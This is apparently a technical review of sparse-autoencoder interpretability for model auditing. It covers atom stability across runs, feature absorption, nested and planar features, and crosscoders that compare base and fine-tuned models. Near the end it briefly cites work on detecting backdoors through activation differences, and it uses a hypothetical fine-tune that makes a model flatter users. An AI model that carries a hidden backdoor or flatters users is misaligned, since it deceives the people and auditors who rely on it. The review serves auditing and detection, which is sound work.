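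The two studies can both be right. Atoms like t₁ and t₂ make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all atoms. For an audit, their result is mainly a warning about directions with a large component along p. Subtraction should remove most of that component from a steering vector. A fine-tuning direction measured at the first token is riskier, because in some models the enormous values occur there. The auditor can compute the cosine between the direction and p, and be suspicious of atoms that overlap with p.

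The remaining unstable atoms may reflect different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms from different runs lie mostly in the same subspace, even though the individual atoms do not match. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with 100 true atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself reappeared much more reliably than chance would predict.

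If the same thing happens in language models, the part of a direction that lies in the shared region is well defined, but its division among atoms is not. The evidence for this is weaker than the artificial example suggests. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms effectively span 450–500 of the 768 dimensions, and a shared region this large constrains any particular atom very little. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable atom arises this way.

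### Why crowded atoms reappear more often

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* whether they could predict from one run which atoms would reappear in others. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 atoms in 512 dimensions. They called an atom stable if it had a match in both other runs.

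Stability fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of atoms were never active, and only about 16% of the active ones were stable. Theory gives some reason to expect low stability there. In 512 dimensions, 256 is the largest k at which even the highest possible spark can make every code unique, so there is no margin for error. So many atoms were never active that a general failure of training may also have contributed.

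Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each atom to predict its stability. The most informative was crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable atom scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Crowding alone had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often an atom is active. All six statistics together had an AUROC of 0.869.

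Atoms in more crowded regions were more stable across runs. Lim and colleagues expected the opposite, as coherence would suggest. Replacing an atom with a close neighbour makes little difference, so one would expect different runs to settle on different atoms in a crowded region, and every run to find an isolated direction.

Three controls make it unlikely that crowding merely makes accidental matches easier:

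- They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7. When they labelled the closest pairs as stable anyway, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance, at 0.501.
- They checked whether matched atoms respond to the same text. The median correlation between the activations of matched atoms was 0.90. The second-best match, and the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, had a median correlation of at most 0.03.
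- This agreement was strongest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded tenth. If crowded atoms were matching the wrong neighbours, it should have been weakest there.

The low correlations between neighbours also help reconcile the result with the theory. Coherence measures the overlap between atoms whether or not they are ever active together, and these neighbours mostly are not. They are seldom both needed to reconstruct the same token's activation, so training can place each of them precisely. But a steering vector averages over many tokens, so several crowded atoms can enter its decomposition at once, and their overlap then makes them interchangeable. A crowded atom can therefore be among the most reproducible in the dictionary even though its coefficient in a particular decomposition is among the least certain.

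The result held on larger Pythia models and, less strongly, on GPT-2, where crowding alone scored 0.698. Lim and colleagues also fixed the data order and did not test whether matched atoms have the same causal effect. They kept the first token of each text, whose activation in Pythia-70M is about nine times the typical length. Some of their unstable atoms may therefore be the kind Delisle and Tan describe.

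### Larger dictionaries and other data

The number of atoms an auditor chooses to train affects which atoms appear. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace an existing atom that behaved similarly, while others improved the smaller SAE when added, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Leask then trained another SAE on the larger dictionary's atoms and found that many of them break down into combinations of atoms from a smaller dictionary. Leask concludes that SAEs provide neither a complete list of features nor indivisible ones.

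Peng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that indivisible features exist, and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then find. Suppose activations are exact non-negative sums of at most K atoms from a true dictionary of M atoms. Besides ruling out rivals of the same size and sparsity, their uniqueness theorem rules out two other kinds of dictionary that might describe every activation exactly:

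- one that uses fewer than K atoms per input, whatever its size;
- one that has fewer than M atoms and uses fewer than 2K per input.

So nobody can shorten the descriptions, and saving even one atom doubles the length of the longest description. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and so invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word shortens descriptions of the two together, but describing a tree alone then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

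The theorem needs exact reconstruction and a huge variety of inputs, which no real dataset provides. Their second theorem, the recovery principle, drops exactness. It concerns a dictionary of m atoms, fewer than M, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that use atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. The small dictionary then contains a close match for every atom with

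pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. In other words, a dictionary that is too small still finds the commonest true atoms, and larger ones find more. For this to work, the SAE must use the right K, and no atom may be active only when some other atom is. A separate theorem covers parent and child features, which break the second rule.

The theorem guarantees recovery of only a modest number of atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls like 1/i², that number is proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, it is 64 times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered many more in the paper's simulations.

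To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. If small dictionaries contain true atoms, those atoms should persist in every larger one. Of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 73% and 69%, respectively, had a match in all five larger sizes at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 60% and 66%. More common atoms were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

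They then trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two collections had between 26% and 59% of their SAE atoms in common, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, of their principal components. Principal components depend on the variance of the dataset, so this comparison suggests that SAE atoms capture something more general.

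An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search. Steering vectors and fine-tuning directions are in the residual stream, which in many models has the dominant direction that interferes with TopK. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

The choice of training data may matter more for decomposing a behavioural direction than these averages suggest. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a forum, tried to decompose the refusal direction of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. SAEs trained on web text gave no sparse, interpretable reconstruction, and their most refusal-related atom steered worse than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more relevant atoms. Web text probably contains few assistant refusals, so under the recovery principle, atoms for refusal would fall below the threshold.

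### Useful descriptions or partly recovered atoms

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses. They think the space can be decomposed in many ways, and the random seed determines which one the SAE finds. Peng and colleagues think there is one correct set of atoms, and that each SAE finds the most common ones but fills the rest of its dictionary less reliably.

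The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. About 70% of 4,096 atoms is roughly 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained. All 2,900 could reappear in every run even if most of that dictionary's other atoms did not. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B is about 39,000 atoms, far more than the embedding experiments show to be stable.

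Both views can also explain interpretable orphans. If a model has millions of real but rare features, two SAEs can each find some that the other missed. If there are many useful ways to divide the space, each SAE can find valid categories of its own.

Reappearance rates cluster near 0 and 1, which favours partial recovery for the stable atoms. If each run could divide the space arbitrarily, it would be surprising for half the atoms in GPT-2 to reappear in at least 95% of runs. Tests on artificial data also support partial recovery. In one test in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), with about 9,000 true atoms, TopK dictionaries scored 0.67 for agreement between seeds and 0.81 for recovery of the truth, while SAEs based on matching pursuit scored 0.98 and 0.99. Agreement and correctness rose together in this test, but artificial data contain true atoms by construction, and whether real activations contain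 them is in dispute.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no single trend. When they went from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, the share of unstable atoms fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Partial recovery predicts that a larger dictionary will have more atoms that are rare and poorly determined, so lower average agreement would not refute it.

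A better test would look for the orphans from many small SAEs in one much larger SAE. Most should appear there if they are real but rare features, and most should be missing if they are arbitrary mixtures. For now, common atoms that reappear in nearly every run are good candidates for real structure in the activations, while an atom found in only one run is not. Even for the common atoms, only interventions can show that the model uses them.

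### The chance that a ten-atom explanation reappears

Suppose an auditor explains a direction with ten atoms and then trains the dictionary again with a new seed. If each atom reappears with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the chance that all ten reappear is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

or about 6%. On average seven or eight of the ten would come back, so the second report would look familiar but almost always differ somewhere.

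Independence probably fails, for two reasons. The first is that 0.75 is an average over atoms with very different rates. If all ten atoms have rates of at least 0.95, the chance for all ten together is at least 60%. If even one has a rate of 0.05, that chance is at most 5%. Atoms differed widely in Li's vision experiments. In the setting where 41% of matched pairs passed the output test, 33% of atoms passed in all four other runs. If every atom had the same pass rate and passed independently in each run, only 3% would have done so.

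Explanations also don't sample the dictionary at random. In the GPT-2 experiments, stable atoms outnumber unstable ones by about five to one and are active more than twice as often, so the ratio on a typical token is closer to thirteen to one. A decomposition that uses atoms in these proportions would do better than 6%, while one that uses rare, specialised atoms to explain a narrow fine-tune would do worse.

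The second reason is that atoms may appear and disappear together. If a run divides a plane differently, it changes every atom in that plane at once. When failures cluster in this way, more runs have no failures. If the ten atoms always reappeared or disappeared together, the chance that all of them reappear would be 75%. Dependence can also lower the chance. For example, it could be zero if a run has room for only one of two competing atoms. The auditor therefore cannot work out the chance from the reappearance rates of single atoms, and has to check all ten together in each new run.

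Even finding all ten atoms does not mean that the explanation has reappeared. Nelson and colleagues observe that dictionaries can be fairly stable while their codes are not, so the new code may not use those atoms. The threshold is also loose. If the atoms are perpendicular, each counterpart has a cosine of 0.7 with its original, and the deviations are unrelated, then the same ten coefficients produce a vector whose cosine with the first reconstruction is also only about 0.7.

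### Making the runs agree

Combining several dictionaries is the simplest way to get a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of independent SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It did about as well as an ordinary dictionary on variance explained and standard benchmarks. Stable atoms dominated even with a modest number of source SAEs. During the final training, however, some atoms drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Those directions evidently help reconstruction, so the pooled dictionary may leave out real but rare features, which could include the ones a narrow fine-tune changes.

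Another approach adds a penalty on the size of the weights, to push training towards one simple solution. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. By Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, the shared fraction of live atoms rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left far fewer atoms alive, 1,699 instead of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared atoms therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the one in the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would do about as well, but they have not yet tested this.

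They also report that steering with single atoms succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. They steered only with atoms that had a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled atoms in the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of 300 in the penalised SAE did. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8%.

Even by the looser test on decoder atoms alone, fewer than 10% of atoms in their ordinary SAEs had a match, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at k = 64 on the same layer of the same model. The two studies used different dictionary sizes and may also have trained for different lengths. In Lim and colleagues' own runs, longer training raised the stable share from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only atoms that matched in either all or none of the other runs. An auditor therefore can't rely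 on a stability figure from a published study of the same model, and has to measure stability on dictionaries trained the same way as those in the audit.

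## Correlated, nested and multi-dimensional features

Two training runs can also learn different dictionaries when one feature is never active without another, or when a feature has several dimensions and no natural axes. In either case, many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, and more data of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

### Moving a parent's direction into its child

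Call a feature a child if it is active only when another feature, its parent, is active too. For example, text about medical dosages is always about medicine. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child. A token with both features has the activation p + c, and for any number δ,

p + c = (1 − δ)p + 1·(c + δp)

So a dictionary with the atoms p and c + δp fits this token exactly, just as p and c do, and it also fits tokens that have only the parent. The two dictionaries would differ on a token with only the child, but there are none. Both use two atoms to encode this token, except at δ = 1, where the parent's coefficient is zero and the dictionary with c + δp uses only that atom.

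The choice of δ changes how an auditor reads a steering vector. Suppose all the positive prompts are about dosages, half the negative prompts are about other medical topics, and the rest are about something else. The difference of means is then v = (p + c) − 0.5p = 0.5p + c. Leaving the second atom unscaled to keep the numbers simple, its codes are:

| δ | Code of a dosage token | Code of v | Reading of v |
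| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | more medicine, more dosages |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | more dosages |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | less medicine, more dosages |

Each dictionary gives v exactly one code, so the spark and coherence conditions don't detect the problem. Subtracting codes instead of activations gives the same three answers, so it doesn't detect the problem either. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't apply, because no two supports share only the child.

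Varying strengths limit how much a standard SAE can move. If the parent has strength s and the child has strength t, the parent's new coefficient is s − δt, which must be non-negative. If s is sometimes only a fifth of t, δ can be at most 0.2.

The identity depends only on when the features are active, so it also applies to features with unrelated meanings. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an atom that looked like a child because it was active only when the supposed parent was. But the parent was only weakly active on those inputs, which were unrelated to its concept. Nested activity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

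### Splitting and absorption

Training usually pushes δ toward 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the average sum of coefficients falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Their proof lets the second atom grow longer, which makes its coefficient smaller. With atoms of length 1, the sum on a dosage token still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. Setting δ = 1 also has an advantage in a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the k active atoms to represent something else.

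Chanin and colleagues call the result feature absorption. The parent's atom is inactive wherever the child is active, and the child's atom includes the parent's direction. They reproduced this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four atoms. When the features were active independently, training recovered all four. When one feature (the child, with direction c) could be active only with another (the parent, with direction p), training learned p and p + c.

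Ordinary splitting divides a feature into narrower atoms. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, separate atoms respond to words that start with "l" and with "L". This is harmless if the auditor finds both. Absorption instead leaves an atom that seems to represent the general feature but, for no apparent reason, fails to activate on some inputs that have it.

Atom 6510 in another Gemma SAE, for instance, responds to words that start with S, but not to "short", which activates atom 1085 instead. Atom 1085's cosine with a separately trained "starts with S" direction is 0.12, about a fifth of atom 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing atom 1085 made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" direction out of the atom, removing what remained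 had no significant effect. An auditor who saw a zero for atom 6510 would wrongly conclude that the model was not using the "starts with S" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their test covers only first letters and counts a case only when the main atoms are completely inactive and one other atom dominates, so it misses partial absorption. Partial absorption appeared in their toy model when the parent's strength varied slightly. The parent's coefficient was then 0.22 on a token where its true strength was 1.

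The price of using an extra atom also affects which level of a hierarchy appears. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model each child as a shared parent direction of length 1 plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k children are active, listing them costs λk, where λ is the price per atom. Using only the parent costs λ for the atom and α²k for the error. The parent alone is cheaper when

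λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children.

Averaging favours the parent even more. Suppose ten prompts each mention a different breed of dog, and α = 1. Averaging their activations shrinks each breed-specific part to a tenth of its size, so an atom for "dog" alone explains about 91% of the average's squared length. Decomposing the average then gives "dog", while averaging the codes of the ten activations may give ten breeds, and both answers are correct at different levels of the hierarchy.

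Steering may not show which level of a concept hierarchy the model uses. Zhang and colleagues found that adding parent directions to the activations of Pythia-160M raised the scores of the parent categories, and subtracting them lowered the scores. Child directions had the same median effect. They conclude that the effect belongs to the subspace of the whole family of concepts, not to one parent atom. In their model, each child contains the parent's direction, so the two should have similar effects.

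### When two features are merely correlated

Perfect nesting is an extreme case of correlation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and controlled the correlation between pairs of these concepts in the training data. Most methods, including classifiers trained with the correct labels, got worse once the correlation passed 0.5, even though a couple of examples in which two concepts vary separately are enough in theory to tell them apart.

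Most SAE atoms tracked at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms. Classifiers that predicted a concept from SAE atoms kept improving noticeably as atoms were added, up to at least ten. Steering with one atom usually changed several concepts, even when the training data had no correlations. So even if an atom seems to detect a single concept, steering with it may change others.

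### Which atoms an optimal dictionary can keep

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that covers nesting and other kinds of dependence. It concerns dictionaries that minimise squared error plus a penalty on the sum of non-negative coefficients, with the best possible code for every input. Divide atom j's coefficient on each token by its average over all tokens, and call the result uⱼ. At an optimum, any two atoms i and j must satisfy

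min uⱼ ≤ 1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ max uⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between them, and the minimum and maximum are over tokens where atom i is off.

The upper limit rules out nesting. If j is never active without i, then uⱼ is always zero when i is off, and the limit can then hold only if the cosine is 1, which makes the two atoms identical. With nesting, training could lower i's coefficient wherever j is active and tilt atom j to compensate, as in the nesting identity. A token with j but not i prevents this, because i's coefficient would have to become negative there.

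If atom j has strength 1 on 5% of tokens and is off on the rest, its average strength is 0.05, so uⱼ is 20 when the atom is active. The middle term is at most 2, so a single token with j active and i off satisfies the upper limit.

The lower limit affects atoms that are never off together. If uⱼ is at least 0.5 whenever i is off, the cosine can be at most 0.5. Sparse features that vary independently pass easily. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass easily if their atoms are perpendicular and some tokens belong to no category. Even strongly correlated features can pass if each sometimes covers its full range while the other is off.

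The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the atoms may not match the features exactly even when it holds. Dorrell notes that correlated features still mix slightly whenever the penalty is above zero. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the child feature was active without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's coefficient still fell to 0.67 when both were active.

In Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption are the same solution, in that both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting replaces "dog" with one atom per breed, while absorption keeps a "dog" atom that covers only the breeds without atoms of their own. If the dictionary has no atom for labradors, its optimal "dog" atom tilts towards the labrador direction, so the parent's direction is reliable only if the dictionary also represents the children. Adding atoms without limit doesn't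 produce a final list of features, because the penalty is lowest when every activation is a multiple of a single atom.

The same objective explains pairs of opposite atoms. For data along one line, Dorrell finds that the best non-negative dictionary needs at most two active atoms, pointing in opposite directions. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median. If more than half the data sit at the lowest value, that value is the median, and one atom covers everything above it. Otherwise data lie on both sides of the median and two atoms are needed. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues find that the opposite pairs of frequently active atoms in SAEs for Gemma 2 disappear when the SAE allows negative coefficients. An auditor should read such a pair as one signed quantity.

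### Unfamiliar prompts and fine-tuned models

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On that kind of text, he found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs formed by about 3,700 sufficiently active atoms. This is weak evidence that the atoms match features, because a single token can be enough to satisfy the condition. The condition did fail on other data, and those failures are more informative.

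Failures occurred on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. In English text, one atom responded to foreign words such as "résumé", and another responded to "as" and "like". The second was almost always active without the first. In French text, the foreign-word atom was active so widely that the second was never active without it. This made the foreign-word atom the parent of the second, although the two were not nested in the training data.

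Applying the SAE to other layers gave 146 failing pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. The low count at layer 10 is not reassuring, because the SAE's reconstruction there was worse than guessing the average activation.

Steering prompts often share an unusual property. If every prompt is a multiple-choice question, an atom for that format may be active on all of them, in which case every other atom is its child on those prompts. The dictionary still gives the steering vector a definite code, but how the code divides the vector between these atoms reflects the web text the SAE was trained on. A dictionary trained on the steering prompts could divide it differently.

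Fine-tuning can also nest features. If fine-tuning makes a model flatter users in every reply, the flattery feature is active on every token of those replies, and all the other features become its children. An SAE trained only on those replies could move the constant part of flattery into its offset b, leaving no atom to represent that part. Auditors can run Dorrell's pairwise test on their own prompts or on the fine-tuned model, since the test requires only the codes and the cosines between atoms.

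### Features that fill a plane

Some features may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) clustered SAE atoms and found circles of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2. If activations fill such a circle evenly, no pair of axes in its plane is better than any other. Suppose one SAE training run learns atoms along the coordinate axes of the plane, and another learns perpendicular atoms turned by 45°. The steering vector v = (1, 0) then has coefficients (1, 0) in the first run, which is an increase in a single atom, and (0.71, −0.71) in the second, which is an increase in one atom and a decrease in the other.

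Using one atom at a time doesn't determine the axes. On a full circle, N evenly spaced atoms leave an error of up to sin(π/N) times the activation's length, and rotating them all by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Keeping the error below 5% takes 63 atoms, and keeping it below 2.5% takes 126. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that if a feature fills part of a q-dimensional subspace and an SAE can use only k < q atoms at a time for it, the number of atoms needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((q−k)/k).

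Allowing enough atoms per input may not stop the splitting. The unit vector halfway between two perpendicular atoms needs coefficients that sum to 1.41, but with its own atom it would need a single coefficient of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the penalised loss, even when the dictionary already spans the subspace. The result applies to penalised SAEs with optimal codes, not to TopK.

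*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which an SAE can represent a curved feature. A small fixed group of atoms can span the whole subspace, or many atoms can each cover one region, like tiles. Trained SAEs mix the two inefficiently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the instability between runs arises because many bases and many tilings fit the same shape. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable atoms lie in a more reproducible subspace fits this explanation.

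Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an ideal sparse code recovers a q-dimensional subspace provided that q atoms span it, that the error is small, and that the dictionary passes the coherence test for k = q. For a plane (q = 2), the test requires a mutual coherence below 1/3. If a dictionary tiles the plane with twelve evenly spaced atoms, neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so the guarantee does not cover tiled dictionaries like this one, where it would be most useful.

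Real activations may not fill these circles. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday example on nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text to test whether activations that seem to lie between two days have moved around the ring or been shifted by the context. If the activations lie only along seven spokes, one atom per spoke describes them all, and by the classical theorem for one-atom codes, the data determine the seven directions. If they fill the ring, the data determine only the plane.

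### Sparse blocks instead of sparse atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) divides the dictionary into blocks of r atoms. The encoder computes r coordinates for each block, and the SAE keeps the s blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. It doesn't penalise individual coordinates, so using several atoms within a block is penalised no more than using one. A separate penalty on the sum of the singular values of each block's encoder-decoder product discourages the SAE from using more dimensions per block than necessary.

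The axes inside a block remain arbitrary. Let Dₐ be a block's atoms, z its coordinates and R any rotation. Then

Dₐz = (DₐRᵀ)(Rz)

Rotating the coordinates within a block doesn't change their length, so the SAE selects the same blocks and the penalty stays the same. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the data consist of one feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and the penalty is not too large, every best solution uses a single block that spans the subspace. The block's reconstruction is unique, although its coordinates can still be rotated.

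The proof doesn't cover cases where several features are active at once. For these, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a block version of the coherence guarantee, s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is now the largest cosine between vectors from different blocks. Their GPT-2 model has 4,096 blocks of six atoms in 768 dimensions and uses s = 20, so the guarantee would require μ to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. But μ is at least 0.035 when the atoms within each block are perpendicular, by the argument behind the Welch bound, so the guarantee can hold only up to s = 14. Blocks therefore remove one source of ambiguity, but the worst-case conditions are still hard to meet.

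On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard types of SAE that had the same number of atoms and the same training data:

| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predictive ability kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
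| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The family-absorption comparison is biased toward SASA because it scores whole blocks against single atoms. In a fairer test, a classifier had to identify the member of each family, such as which weekday it was, from either one six-atom block or up to six atoms of a standard SAE. The classifier did much better with the block, so the block keeps together information that standard SAEs spread over more atoms.

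Steering also suggests that the blocks affect the model's behaviour. On Mistral-7B, removing the part of the activation in the month block's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding a vector from that subspace to the activations on other prompts raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from the weekday block or random vectors gave at most 8.3%.

However, a block may have more dimensions than the feature it represents. In tests with known one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions in the matching blocks only from 7.1 to 4.2. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, so knowing that this block changed may not tell an auditor which concept was affected. The auditor would also need to know whether separate training runs find the same blocks, which these scores don't measure.

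### Choosing between atoms, groups and subspaces

The right unit of explanation depends on how the features vary. The table assumes that the other conditions for uniqueness hold:

| How the features behave | What the data can determine | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each varies separately from the others | Each atom, up to order and sign | Single atoms |
| A child is active only with its parent | The parent's direction and the plane of the two | The pair's combined contribution |
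| Two features are always active together but vary in strength | Their plane | The part of v in that plane |
| Two opposite atoms represent one quantity | A line | One signed coefficient |
| A feature fills several dimensions | Its subspace | The part of v in that subspace |

The contribution of a group G is the sum of zⱼdⱼ over its atoms. In the dosage example, this sum is 0.5p + c for every δ, even though the parent's coefficient ranges from 0.5 to −0.5. The child's component perpendicular to the parent is also the same for every δ. So the auditor can report that v adds something specific to dosages, but not whether it adds or removes medicine in general.

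Someone still has to choose the groups. Bhalla and colleagues look for atoms whose activity is strongly correlated or anti-correlated, and show that comparing the atoms' directions alone may not reveal them. A group should be no larger than necessary. The whole activation space is a perfectly reproducible group, but every direction lies in it, so reporting that v does too explains nothing about v.

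An auditor can interpret a group's contribution without relying on its axes by comparing it with labelled examples. For a weekday subspace, these could be the average activations for Monday to Sunday, projected onto the subspace. If v points from the Monday average towards the Thursday average, it does so regardless of which atoms span the subspace.

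## Dictionaries trained on the changes made by fine-tuning

A general dictionary may lack atoms for what a narrow fine-tune changed. For example, the SAEs trained on web text gave no sparse reconstruction of a refusal direction. An auditor who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one can instead train a dictionary on the differences between them, so the dictionary only has to represent the change. But if the change is nearly the same on every input, the differences don't contain enough information to separate its parts.

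### Two ways to learn from a pair of models

The simplest design is an SAE whose input is a difference. Let h be the base model's activation on a token and h′ the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token, and let Δ = h′ − h. Then

f = ReLU(WΔ + c)

Δ̂ = Df + b

Here c and b are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Whatever the two models share on that token cancels in Δ before training starts. Because the coefficients can't be negative, a feature that fine-tuning weakened needs its own atom pointing the opposite way.

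The differences are small. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found that they made up 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer, in a 360-million-parameter model with a hidden backdoor. An SAE trained on ordinary activations could ignore a signal of this size with little increase in reconstruction error, whereas an SAE trained on differences has only that signal to reconstruct.

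A crosscoder takes both activations as input and computes one code f for the pair. Each atom has two vectors, dⱼ for the base model and dⱼ′ for the fine-tuned one:

ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b and ĥ′ = Σ fⱼdⱼ′ + b′

Subtracting the first from the second gives

ĥ′ − ĥ = Σ fⱼ(dⱼ′ − dⱼ) + (b′ − b)

A crosscoder also decomposes the difference between the two models' activations, with dⱼ′ − dⱼ as its atoms. Researchers usually classify these atoms by comparing the lengths of dⱼ, the base model's vector, and dⱼ′, the fine-tuned model's vector. If dⱼ is close to zero, they call the atom new to the fine-tuned model, and if the lengths are similar, they call it shared. Similar lengths don't rule out a change, because the two vectors may point in different directions.

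Because the crosscoder uses a single code for both models, it can also make an old feature look new. Suppose fine-tuning makes an existing feature active on inputs where the base model doesn't use it. On those inputs only h′ contains the feature, but a shared atom would add it to both reconstructions. The crosscoder therefore needs a second atom whose base vector is zero, as it would for a feature the base model lacks.

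### Shared atoms that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the original training objective also makes many shared atoms look new. It adds this penalty to the squared errors of the two models:

λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

One problem is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength s in one of the models, and the atom contributes p towards it. That model's share of the loss is (s − p)² + λp, which is smallest at p = s − λ/2, or at p = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model gets contributions of 0.8 and 0. An auditor would report a new feature, even though fine-tuning had only strengthened an old one. The missing 0.15 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

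The other problem, latent decoupling, is a failure of uniqueness. If a feature has the same direction and the same strength, 1, in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 whether the dictionary uses one shared atom or two atoms, one for each model. Both dictionaries also reconstruct the activations equally well, so training can return either. With the second, the auditor would report one feature gained and another lost when nothing had changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine of 1 between the two directions. Decoupling may also explain a result from a comparison of a base model with an assistant, published in a research note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The interpretable atoms "exclusive" to each model were similar in number and responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour.

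Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a test they call Latent Scaling. For an apparently new atom, they find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β = Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ′·h(x) / ( ‖dⱼ′‖² Σ fⱼ(x)² ), summed over inputs x

They then divide β by the corresponding value for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, so applying the test to each separately shows which problem occurred.

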